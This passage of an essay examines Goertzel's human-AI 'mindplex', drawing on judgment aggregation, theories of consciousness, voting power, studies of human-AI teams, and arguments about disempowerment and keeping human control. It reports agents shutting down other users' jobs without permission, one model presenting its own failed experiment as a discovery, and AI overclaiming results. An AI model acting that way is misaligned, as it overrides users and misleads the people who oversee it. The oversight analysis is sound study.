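In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honored the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94 percent of cases, but that agent often didn't read it until after the order had gone through. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honored the request 73.1 percent of the time, compared with 45.5 percent in a rerun without the block.

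Larger groups also had more inactive agents. As the computing teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever did anything fell from 82 to 25 percent.

These results support Goertzel's choice to put an AI in the middle of a mindplex. They also suggest that members can keep their own representatives if somebody coordinates the representatives' work, which is closer to his definition than one agent that does everything. But the leader of the computing teams could balance users' interests easily, because the researchers had already decided how much each user's work was worth and told the leader to maximize the total. A mindplex would have no such valuations, and the three kinds of volition are meant to produce them.

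A high total can also hide bad treatment of individuals. In the computing scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with these unauthorized changes usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them.

### When majorities contradict each other

Even an AI that understood every member perfectly could not always follow the majority on every question. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) showed how general it is.

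Suppose three members of a mindplex are considering a ban on a new technology. P is the claim that the technology is dangerous, and Q is the claim that a ban would work. They all agree that the group should ban it only if both are true.

| | P: it is dangerous | Q: a ban would work | P and Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

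A majority believes the technology is dangerous, and a majority believes a ban would work, but a majority also denies that both are true. The majority view is therefore inconsistent even though each person's views are consistent. This is called the discursive dilemma.

A group that reasons from its majority views can even do something that none of its members wants. In an example from List and Pettit, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each claim has a two-to-one majority, so the majority views together support it.

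Another voting rule won't solve the problem. List and Pettit consider every rule that turns the judgments of two or more people into judgments for the group, when the questions include P, Q, "P and Q" and its negation. They ask for three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any combination of members' views, as long as each member's own views are rational.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which views.
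- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

They proved that no rule can meet all three and always give the group rational views. Here "rational" means complete (the views include each claim or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (they include whatever follows from them).

The three members above show why. Two people accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both". Anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat these claims alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness forces it to accept "P and Q", which contradicts its rejection of P. The proof for larger groups is similar.

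So a collective that has to take a consistent position on every question must sometimes overrule a majority of its members on at least one question. In this example, it has to reject what two of the three members believe about the danger, about whether a ban would work, or about whether both claims are true.

Goertzel's aggregated volition has the same problem. It requires consistency, so the program would look for the consistent set of views closest to the members' own. One simple way to measure closeness is to count the questions on which a set differs from each member's views and add up the counts. Ana's views differ from Ben's on two questions and from Chloe's on two, for a total of four. Ben's views and Chloe's views also total four each, and rejecting both P and Q totals five. Closeness alone therefore produces a three-way tie, and the program's other criteria would decide whether there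 is a ban.

### How a group can still answer to its members

List and Pettit describe four workable ways for a group to avoid both being irrational and ignoring its members, though each requires giving something up.

Members could talk until their views fit together better. Majority voting is safe if an odd number of members can line up in a single order so that, on every question, everyone who says yes stands on one side and everyone who says no stands on the other. A mediator like the Habermas Machine might help, but Tessler and colleagues measured agreement on each question separately. People can move closer on each question without lining up in this way.

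The group could also require a very large majority. With k questions, it stays consistent if it accepts only claims that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. For the three questions about the ban, that means more than two-thirds, so the group would accept none of the disputed claims. For 100 questions, it means more than 99 percent. Such a rule might suit a rare decision where doing nothing is acceptable, such as a Transcension, for which Goertzel's steward would need the vast majority's consent, but it would leave a mind that has to act every day unable to do so.

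A third option is to vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow. The ban would then pass. But people often disagree about which questions are the premises, and they can vote tactically. Ben, who opposes the ban, could stop it by pretending to think the technology is safe. He couldn't do this in a mindplex that read his thoughts directly.

Finally, the group could let someone decide. List and Pettit suggest that this person's authority might cover only cases where the majority views conflict. It could also be provisional, so that members could appeal to an independent judiciary if enough of them thought the person had misused it. Company directors similarly keep the company's policies consistent but can face a shareholder revolt. With these limits, the group can be fairly rational and still answer to its members, even though it sometimes overrules them.

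The AGI at the center of a mindplex would be the obvious candidate for this job. Members would need to know when it had overruled them, and the judges would have to be independent of it. Members would also need enough voting power to bring an appeal and replace the AGI's decision.

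## Whether a person and a collective can both be minds

An AGI could govern a group fairly without the group having a mind. But a mindplex, by definition, has a theater of consciousness in every member and another at the collective level. If a theater is only a system for directing attention, engineers could probably build both levels. If it also involves experience, one leading theory implies that a whole and its parts can't both be conscious.

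Nobody can yet settle whether a person and a collective can both be minds. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel lists ten features that might be essential to consciousness and argues that we don't know which of them are. One is privacy. Perhaps only the person who has an experience can know it directly, however closely others connect to that person. If so, members could send the collective signals about what they feel, but they could not share the feelings themselves.

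### A workspace above the members' own

For a group to have its own stage in Baars's sense, ideas would have to compete for the group's attention, and the winning idea would have to guide what the group does next, even while most members are thinking about something else. A billion people may attend to a World Cup final at once, but each does so on a separate stage, so the group has no stage of its own.

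Wallace (2006), in *Machine Hyperconsciousness*, argues that institutions can already sustain several workspaces at once, though these work more slowly than a person's single one. The argument uses a model in which random pairs of 1,000 modules are linked. The modules could be processes in a brain or people and departments in an institution. Up to about 500 links, only small clusters form. Beyond that a giant cluster appears, and at about 693 links it contains half the modules. Wallace treats such a cluster as a workspace. An institution's modules can belong to several clusters at the same time, so a hospital might deal with an outbreak and a budget crisis together. If one workspace passes information to another too quickly, the message gets distorted, a problem Wallace compares to rushed shift changes in emergency rooms.

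This is better evidence for group attention than for a group mind. Gossip could link half the staff of a company without the company thinking about the gossip. Wallace's workspaces also exist side by side, whereas a mindplex needs one above its members that helps control the whole. Wallace distinguishes cognition from consciousness, since much of what a brain does is unconscious.

Still, global workspace theory doesn't rule out a workspace made of people who have workspaces themselves. If anything, it allows too many workspaces. Mørch (2025), in *Why Consciousness Can't Overlap*, points out that a brain's workspace minus one neuron would still be a workspace, whichever neuron is removed. If a workspace is enough for consciousness, every brain contains an enormous number of overlapping conscious systems. Supporters could add a rule that only the largest overlapping workspace is conscious.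 But a collective workspace that included its members' workspaces would be larger than any of them, so this rule would make the collective conscious and its members unconscious.

### The exclusion rule

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) already has a rule of this kind, based on integration rather than size. IIT measures integration with a quantity called Φ (phi), which is roughly how much a system as a whole constrains its own past and future states, beyond what its parts would do separately. To calculate Φ, a researcher finds the division of the system that reduces this constraint the least and measures the reduction. Two people who never interact have a joint Φ of zero.

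Under the exclusion rule, when systems overlap, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious. For example, *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) explains that a brain almost certainly integrates information with the rest of the body. But some region of the brain integrates more by itself, so that region is conscious and the whole body isn't.

Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch apply the rule to groups in *Consciousness* (2014). Two people in conversation form a system with a Φ above zero but far below that of either brain, so under the rule there are only two minds. In a simplified model, five small systems each have a Φ of 0.19, while the larger system they form has a Φ of only 0.03.

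Suppose engineers connect two people, Ana and Ben, more and more tightly, while each brain's own Φ stays at 10. The numbers here and below are invented.

| Link between Ana and Ben | Φ of the pair | Who is conscious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | Ana and Ben |
| Conversation | 0.1 | Ana and Ben |
| Implants that share some sensations | 4 | Ana and Ben |
| A dense connection between their brains | 9.9 | Ana and Ben |
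| The same connection with a few more fibers | 10.1 | Only the pair |

The two people and the collective are never all minds at the same time. The last step hardly changes the wiring, but it replaces the two people's separate experiences with a new one. An exact tie in integrated information wouldn't let all three be minds either, because the latest version of IIT requires a unique maximum, as Mørch notes.

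Tononi and Koch predict the same jump in reverse. If doctors gradually weakened the about 200 million fibers that connect the two halves of a brain, one mind would suddenly become two. In an interview, organism.earth's *DMT and Integrated Information Theory* (2025), Koch also says that if his brain and the interviewer's became integrated enough, both men would be "gone" and a single new mind would see out of four eyes.

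*Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction* (2017) applies Φ to groups of people and computers and finds that it predicted group performance in two cases. It also points out that if a participatory democracy became more integrated than its citizens' brains, all of its citizens would suddenly become unconscious under the exclusion rule. It suggests weakening or dropping the rule.

But the rule applies only to systems that share parts. An AGI running on its own hardware shares no neurons with the people who use it, so IIT allows both the AGI and the people to be conscious. The AGI would then be a separate mind that receives input from them, rather than a mind composed of them.

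The hardware matters too. Tononi and Koch suspect that even a computer simulating a human brain would break up into many tiny systems, each with very little Φ. If so, a mindplex run from an ordinary data center would have conscious human members, but the collective itself would have almost no experience. The members probably wouldn't be absorbed into it, since their connections would pass through machines that integrate very little information.

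*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) bases the exclusion rule on the observation that every experience has definite limits. A person looking at a bedroom sees what is in front of them, not just the left half and not the wall behind them as well. This seems true, but it doesn't rule out another experience using the same neurons, just as France's definite border doesn't prevent Paris, which is inside France, from having its own.

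Tononi and Koch also argue that if one mechanism contributed to two overlapping minds, we'd be counting its effects twice. But the populations of Paris and France both include Parisians, and this causes an error only if someone adds the two figures.

Experiments haven't tested the rule directly. Nautilus describes a project in which 14 laboratories compared IIT with global workspace theory, after supporters of both had agreed in advance on which results would support each theory. The laboratories investigated whether the signs of consciousness lie toward the back of the brain or the front. Neither answer would settle whether two conscious systems can overlap.

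Another argument against overlap doesn't rely on IIT. Mørch attributes it to the philosopher Pierfrancesco Basile, who holds that each part of an experience depends on the rest, so coffee in Naples doesn't taste quite like coffee in Edinburgh. If the collective felt Ana's headache among a billion other sensations, it would be a different headache. Mørch finds the argument powerful but its premise doubtful. Even if the argument works, it rules out only a collective that has the same experiences as its members. A collective could still have its own experiences, caused by those of its members.

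### Whether the United States is conscious

Schwitzgebel thinks group minds may already exist. His book *The Weirdness of the World* has a chapter titled "If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious". Materialists believe people are conscious because of how their matter is organized and what it does. They would presumably accept that an alien with a very different body could be conscious, perhaps even one whose thinking parts weren't attached to each other. The United States is also a physical thing whose parts exchange huge amounts of information. It monitors itself, pursues goals and responds to threats. A materialist who accepts that such an alien could be conscious, but denies that the United States could be, has to explain what the United States lacks.

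The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a more extreme case, in which each person in a huge population does the job of one neuron. If consciousness depends only on function, the population should be conscious. Block considered this a reason to reject that view of consciousness, while Schwitzgebel is willing to accept such conclusions.

Tononi and Koch answer that the exclusion rule denies America a mind, because Americans' brains are far more integrated than America is. The philosopher Christian List also rejects group consciousness on the basis of IIT. *What it might be like to be a group agent* replies that List rejects it too quickly, since groups could in principle integrate enough information to be conscious, though their experience would probably be very unlike ours. This reply is alarming if one also accepts the exclusion rule, because a group that integrated more information than its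 members' brains do would replace their minds.

Goertzel's original distinction between societies and mindplexes suggests another answer, that most of a country's thinking happens inside individual people. This is a matter of degree, though, and nobody knows how much thinking has to happen between people before the group feels anything.

If Schwitzgebel is right, it is already common for a group and its members both to be conscious. This does little to protect the members, since a conscious United States could still draft its citizens into a war.

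A conscious collective would also have interests of its own, and people would have to decide how much those count. Suppose Ana has a toothache and the collective feels the very same pain. According to Mørch, the philosophers Luke Roelofs and Jeff Sebo suggested in 2024 that perhaps only the experience matters morally, so one pain with two subjects counts once. This would be good for the members, because otherwise a mind that shared the pleasures of a billion people could claim to matter as much as all of them together. But the collective's other experiences would still count, and a superintelligent collective might have many.

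### Divided brains and joined brains

The closest real cases are people whose brain halves surgeons have separated and twins whose brains are connected from birth.

Surgeons sometimes cut the main bundle of fibers between the two halves of the brain to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. Closer to Truth's *phenomenal disunities in the split brain* describes an experiment in which a patient who has had this surgery sees the word "key" on the left and "ring" on the right. The right half of the brain receives "key" and controls the left hand, which picks out a key. The left half, which controls speech, receives "ring", so the patient claims to have found a ring.

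The two halves of a split brain can even act against each other. In *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness*, Koch describes a patient who was asked how many seizures she had had since surgery. Her right hand held up two fingers, and her left hand pushed them down. Later she raised three fingers on one hand and one on the other, and her hands fought until she burst into tears.

Koch concludes that these patients have two conscious minds. But in everyday life they walk, talk and behave normally, and they say they feel like one person, although only the half that can speak can report this. The halves also seem to share some information, which leads other philosophers to think that the two minds partly overlap. The experiments control what each half sees, so they are good evidence about which information each half can access, but they don't show how many experiences there are.

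If Koch is right, these patients are also a reason to be careful about inferring a collective mind from coordinated behavior. Two minds that can't see into each other live as one person without a third mind above them, apparently with the help of a shared body and unconscious cues.

The twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan are joined at the head and have connected brains. Mørch reports that Tatiana can see what both of Krista's eyes see, while Krista can see through only one of Tatiana's. Several philosophers conclude that the twins' consciousness partly overlaps. But a signal from one eye might instead produce a separate experience in each brain, as one broadcast produces pictures on two televisions.

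Most of what the public knows about the twins comes from family members, doctors and documentaries, and there is very little controlled research. Still, they are clearly two people. Sotala and Valpola expected a direct connection between brains to produce one mind, but the twins suggest that a limited connection can leave two minds. The twins offer no evidence of a third mind, which a mindplex would add.

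### Feeling like one mind

Montes and Goertzel look for evidence in unusual states of consciousness, including those that arise in mind-body practices. They propose that the theaters of a global brain would correspond to basic features of consciousness and reality that people discover in these states. Engineers could then build those features into a mindplex while also working on its ethics and values. These states might be a useful source of design ideas, but the proposal assumes that they reveal how minds and reality work, rather than how an altered brain behaves.

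A person can also feel united with everything without being connected to anyone else. Koch took the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT and lost all sense of self, memory and time. He felt that he was the universe, and he still asks whether he had reached a universal mind or only an unusual brain state. Since one brain can produce this feeling alone, people who report it together may be having separate but similar experiences.

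Researchers could test a group that claims to have fused by showing one member a number and asking another what it was. A correct answer would be remarkable, but it would show that the members can communicate, not that they share a mind. Research on non-ordinary states of consciousness is also at an early stage. Timmermann, Bauer and colleagues say in *A neurophenomenological approach to non-ordinary states of consciousness* that researchers still lack a unifying framework for studying hypnosis, meditation and psychedelics.

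These reports may be more useful as a warning. Albantakis and colleagues note that people can have experiences without any sense of self. A member could therefore feel blissfully united with a collective even after losing the ability to disagree with it, and might not complain.

### Whether the person would survive

The philosopher Susan Schneider, in *Artificial You* (2019), argues that people who try to merge with AI may end their own lives without realizing it. Whether they would depends on what a person is. If you are your living brain, you don't survive its replacement. If you are a pattern of memories and traits, you can survive small changes, but a radical enhancement might leave a different pattern. A pattern can also be copied while you are still alive, and the copy would be somebody else, so sharing your pattern can't be enough to make someone you. Schneider also thinks nobody yet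 knows whether microchips can support consciousness.

The usual reply is that people could merge gradually. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines replacing neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person would go on talking and acting normally and would notice no change. It would be strange if their consciousness were fading while they sincerely reported that it wasn't. If no single replacement ends the person, perhaps the whole series doesn't either.

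This is a good reason to think that a perfect prosthesis might preserve a mind. It is much less informative about joining a mindplex, because the chips in the example leave the person's thinking unchanged, while a merger is supposed to transform it. Supporters of IIT also reject the inference from normal behavior to consciousness. Tononi and Koch hold that a machine with a Φ of zero could reproduce everything a person says and does, so if consciousness were lost, the person's reports of feeling fine wouldn't reveal it.

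Under the exclusion rule, Ana and Ben could add one fiber at a time for twenty years and still lose their separate minds in an instant. Adding the wiring slowly therefore doesn't guarantee the gradual personal change Goertzel hopes for.

### What the safety case needs

The safety case for a mindplex requires members with wills of their own. People can correct an AGI's mistakes, withhold their help or refuse consent only if they can still reach a different conclusion from the collective and act on it. The collective itself doesn't have to feel anything, because a steward could protect people without having experiences, and having them wouldn't prevent it from tyrannizing people.

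This favors loose connections, in which people take part through text, speech and ordinary computers and keep separate brains. None of these theories gives a strong reason to think that their individual minds would disappear. The collective might then have no experience, or its experience might belong entirely to the AGI. The result might therefore not meet Goertzel's definition in the fullest sense, but that would matter little for a guardian.

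A complete merger would have a much greater downside, because it would defeat the purpose of the steward's consent rule. The steward would be asking itself for permission if the humans whose agreement it needed had already fused with it.

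## How much the human members would decide

People could keep their own minds in a mindplex and still have no say in what it does. It is easy to overestimate how much say they have, because a member can take part in a decision in several ways:

- Members are **included** if the collective receives their views.
- They **contribute** if it uses something they supplied, such as an idea or a correction.
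- They have **influence** if the decision would have been different had they wanted something different.

Suppose a city asks its residents about a new bridge, and 10,000 people reply, so all of them are included. The architect copies the shape of the arch from a teacher's sketch, so the teacher also contributes. But nobody who replied has any influence over whether the bridge is built, because the mayor has already signed the contract and would build it even if everyone objected.

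A mindplex could likewise listen to everyone on Earth and use many of their ideas without giving people any influence. They would then be unable to correct its mistakes.

### Votes and power

When a group votes, the Banzhaf power index gives a rough measure of each member's influence. To calculate it, list every combination of yes and no votes that the other members could cast. Then count the combinations in which this member's vote changes the result:

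power = combinations in which the member's vote changes the result / all combinations of the other members' votes

To compare members, divide each one's power by the total for the group, so that the shares add up to 100 percent.

A small mindplex might consist of three humans with one vote each and an AI with three votes. A proposal would need four votes to pass.

| Humans voting yes | Combinations | Total if the AI votes no | Total if the AI votes yes | Does the AI's vote change the result? |
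| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | No |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | Yes |

The AI's vote changes the result in seven of the eight combinations. A human's vote changes it only when the other members' yes votes add up to three. This happens in one combination out of eight, where the AI votes yes and the other two humans vote no. The AI therefore has 7/(7 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 70 percent, of the power, although it has only half the votes. Each human has 10 percent.

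If the AI gets a fourth vote and the requirement stays at four, which is still a majority, the AI can pass anything alone. The humans can neither pass nor block anything. Their share of the power falls from 30 percent to zero, even though they still hold three of the seven votes.

This happens in real institutions. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, showed in 1965 that three of the six members of a county board in New York had votes that could never change the result.

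The rules can also work in the humans' favor. If the humans in the first example agree to vote as a bloc, neither they nor the AI can pass anything alone, so each side has half the power. But any human who disagrees with the bloc gives up an independent vote. If every proposal needs all six votes, each of the four members has 25 percent of the power. But each member's vote changes the result in only one of the eight ways the other three can vote, because the group can rarely agree to do anything. If the AI has four of seven votes and a simple majority decides, voting as a bloc gives the humans no power.

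The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which real votes never are, and it doesn't capture whether the AI has shaped what people think before they vote. It also misses control over the agenda. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have to choose one project and rank the options as follows:

- Ana: hospital, school, railway
- Ben: school, railway, hospital
- Chloe: railway, hospital, school

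Among the three humans, a majority prefers the hospital to the school, a majority prefers the school to the railway, and a majority prefers the railway to the hospital. An AI with no votes decides the order in which they compare the projects. By the index, the humans share all the power equally and the AI has none, yet the AI can get any project it likes by keeping it back until the final vote. If it wants the hospital, it has them choose between the school and the railway first. The school wins, then loses to the hospital.

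The AI's speed also limits how much the human members decide. If an AI settles 10,000 questions a day and people have time to vote on 20 of them, people decide at most 0.2 percent of the questions, however much power they have over those 20. Somebody also has to choose which 20 they vote on.

### What people add to AI

A collective has a practical reason to leave decisions to people if their judgment improves the results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the standard source of evidence on this, combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI did separately and together.

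Vaccaro and colleagues express the differences in standard deviations so that they can compare tasks scored in different ways. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but they did worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better alone, adding people made the result worse by 0.54. One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

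| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. People who are bad at it sometimes overrule the AI when it is right.

This is awkward for a mindplex because over 95 percent of the systems in the analysis had a human make the final decision after hearing from the AI. Many people would choose that arrangement for safety. It works well while people are better than the AI but reduces accuracy once the AI is better. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it gave its answer, made no significant difference.

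Human-AI teams lost the most performance on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options. On open-ended tasks such as writing, the teams did slightly better than humans or AI alone, but the gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents repeat the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 study. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse, by 0.35, than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. That loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. Because every paper had to pass peer review first, most probably tested models well behind today's.

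The 2026 analysis did find better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This supports giving human members specific jobs instead of having them approve everything, though the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

Studies of current models help to show which jobs people should keep. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents tried to correct ten kinds of misbehavior in another model, including deception and flattery. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Starting from human ideas didn't help the agents. But the agents could use benchmark scores to check whether each attempt was an improvement, and Chen and colleagues chose such problems partly because success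 on them is easy to measure.

AI does worse when it has to find a new direction for itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the agents' best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gains. Owen and Bye also warn that the AI will claim to have done better than it did.

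Epoch AI, the research group that runs that test, has also tried to automate its own work. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the group gave six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. In October, the two best models met 65 percent of those standards on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

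One of the mistakes shows why the missing 35 percent matters. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. A person who read only its conclusions would have been misled, and catching the error required checking how the experiment was set up.

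The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that needed judgment. When Epoch asked for a graphic and supplied many examples of Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1, the other leading model, crammed in too much information. A human designer given the same task drew a clean, simple chart. In November, Epoch tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees.

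People still help judge what matters and notice when a result makes no sense. They may not keep this advantage for long. Epoch has already dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

These studies all compare people's work with a right answer or a professional standard, but many of a mindplex's most important choices would have neither. For example, no experiment can establish how much risk people should accept in return for faster medical progress. People have a claim to decide such questions because they have to live with the result, whether or not their involvement makes the collective more capable.

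### Competition from AI without human members

A collective that gives people this say may have to compete with AI systems that don't. Goertzel and Pitt concede that self-improving AGI will ultimately develop far greater intelligence than "any system possessing humans as a significant component", unless someone restricts its development. They also argue that governments probably won't succeed in restricting it. If both claims are right, the human-AI mindplex will eventually stop being the most capable mind.

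Goertzel's later writing supports the same conclusion. In *Superintelligence* (2015), a long review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of that name, he agrees that the gap between superhuman AGI and a very smart person will resemble the gap between a person and a mouse.

Bostrom gives physical reasons for expecting this in his 2014 book. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Signals in the brain travel at up to 120 meters per second, while signals in a computer can approach the speed of light. A brain also has to fit inside a skull. Linking many brains doesn't make any of them faster. Bostrom also worries that if many AIs compete with no single winner, minds that do nothing but work might displace those that enjoy anything. The result would be what he calls "a Disneyland without children", a wealthy civilization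 with nobody to benefit from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would have little use for people, even as workers or trading partners, because it could use the same materials and energy to build something better suited to almost any job. This challenges the idea that the AI in a mindplex would keep people because it draws on their thinking. The argument assumes that the AI doesn't value people for their own sake, and developers might be able to build one that does. But then people's safety would depend on the AI's values rather than on their usefulness to it.

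Jan Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming a hostile AI or a sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has to take some account of what they want. If AI did the work and generated the state's revenue, the government would lose much of that incentive, as sometimes happens in countries with large oil revenues. Losing influence in one area would weaken people in others, since companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to change the laws. People might keep the right to vote even as elections decided less and less.

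This seems to me the most serious of these arguments for a mindplex, because it could happen to a collective that everyone joined willingly and whose AI never broke a rule.

#### How fast the pressure is growing

AI is already changing the balance of work inside the companies that build it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying AI's effect on research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent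 more acceleration over the next year.

Doubling the pace requires making the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment.

1. Models improve through more computing power and through better software. If the growth in computing power stays the same, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
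2. Better software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work. Tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times as much work, so a factor of two to three requires a factor of about four to nine.
3. The easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, so keeping it up takes more work still. Cotra's rough guess is a factor of ten.

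Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. The second step depends on a very simple model, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain.

These findings partly favor human-AI teams, because today's fastest AI research still comes from people working with AI. But they also show how much of a disadvantage waiting for people could become. In a made-up example, a project takes 100 days, and people spend ten of those days on decisions they have reserved for themselves. A rival lets its AI make these decisions too.

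| How much AI speeds up the work it does | Days with human decisions | Days for the rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 100 | 100 |
| 10 times | 19 | 10 |
| 100 times | 10.9 | 1 |

The people take the same ten days in every row. At first their decisions don't make the project slower than its rival, but by the last row they make it almost eleven times slower. A collective could speed up by giving people less time or fewer decisions, but this would usually reduce their influence.

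### Keeping control under competition

Goertzel and Pitt's concession is about intelligence, but people can control a system without supplying most of its intelligence. For example, a judge who knows nothing about engineering can stop the construction of a dam. People might keep that kind of authority in several ways, even over a collective that no longer needs their ideas.

#### Stopping the rivals

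Goertzel's steward would hold back competing AI by force, which would let the collective take as long as its human members needed. Goertzel and Pitt give reasons to doubt that governments could do the same. They expect an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that makes it obvious to the public that human-level AGI is near. After that, some countries would press ahead for the benefits while others were still negotiating, and secret AGI research would be harder to detect than a nuclear test. A ban before the Sputnik moment would be no easier, since nobody could say where profitable ordinary AI ends and AGI begins. They ask how anyone would stop a hedge fund programmer from adding better machine-learning code to a trading system. They also fear that if many countries broke a ban, AGI would be left to those least concerned with ethics.

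They were probably too pessimistic about detection. Companies now train the most advanced models in enormous data centers, which are much easier to find than a programmer. But as software improves, a given level of ability requires less computing power, so inspectors would have to look for smaller projects each year.

Even a steward that succeeded would solve only part of the problem, because having no rivals would leave it free either to consult people or to ignore them.

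#### Owning the AI

People might own the AI systems and live on the profits. Ownership doesn't require skill, so people could remain owners after AI does all the work. Ownership could also be spread widely, for example by giving everyone an equal share.

Shares that carry votes have the same problem as the AI's fourth vote. If a founder holds 51 percent of a company's votes and a million people hold the rest, the million have no power under majority rule. Equal shares would avoid this, but the owners would still depend on managers for information. Absentee landlords had full legal rights over their estates but relied on an agent for the accounts, so a dishonest agent had plenty of opportunity to cheat them. If the agent is also much more intelligent than the owner, the owner needs an independent way to check the accounts.

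Property rights also depend on courts and police to enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies most strongly here, because if AI runs those institutions too, the owners' rights depend on the systems they are supposed to own.

#### Choosing the goals and leaving the details

People could decide what the collective should aim for and let the AI work out how to achieve it. This would take little of their time, so it would reduce the delay from human decisions. It also fits the finding that teams do better when people and AI handle different parts of a task.

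In a recent twelve-week experiment with a version of this, 936 AI agents run by 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed 936 studies. According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), the human operators chose topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code, and in the first laboratory 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. But they produced few new ideas, and Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that they still needed human guidance.

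This is encouraging, but most of the experiments used fairly small language models so that anyone could check a result by running the code. Running code can't show whether a new transport policy has made a city happier.

Goals are also hard to separate from details. If people tell an AI to reduce road deaths, it could improve car brakes or ban people from driving. Most of what people care about depends on which method it chooses, and they can't list every unacceptable method in advance.

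The AGI design that Goertzel and Pitt recommend has a similar weakness. Developers set a few top-level goals, and the AGI derives smaller goals from them. But Goertzel and Pitt say one of the top-level goals should be to understand the others better, so what the goals mean would change as the AGI learned. They also accept that an AGI may not always pursue its explicit goals, because other processes in the system can interfere.

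Control over goals is therefore much safer if people can also examine some of the details. They could investigate a fixed number of the AI's decisions each month, chosen at random, as tax authorities do with returns. This would take the same amount of time however fast the AI worked. But if the AI made a hundred times as many decisions, the chance of examining any one of them would fall to a hundredth of what it was, so audits would be better at catching repeated bad decisions than a single disastrous one.

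#### Holding a veto

The law could require human approval for the most important decisions, so that the collective could not make them without the humans' votes, however many votes the AI had. Goertzel's 2004 rule for a Transcension works this way. A veto takes little time if people use it only for rare decisions, and they can say no without designing an alternative.

A veto gives its holders influence only if they can understand what they are approving and can realistically refuse it. People who install an app, for example, can veto its terms of service, but almost nobody reads the terms, and those who do usually accept them because they need the app.

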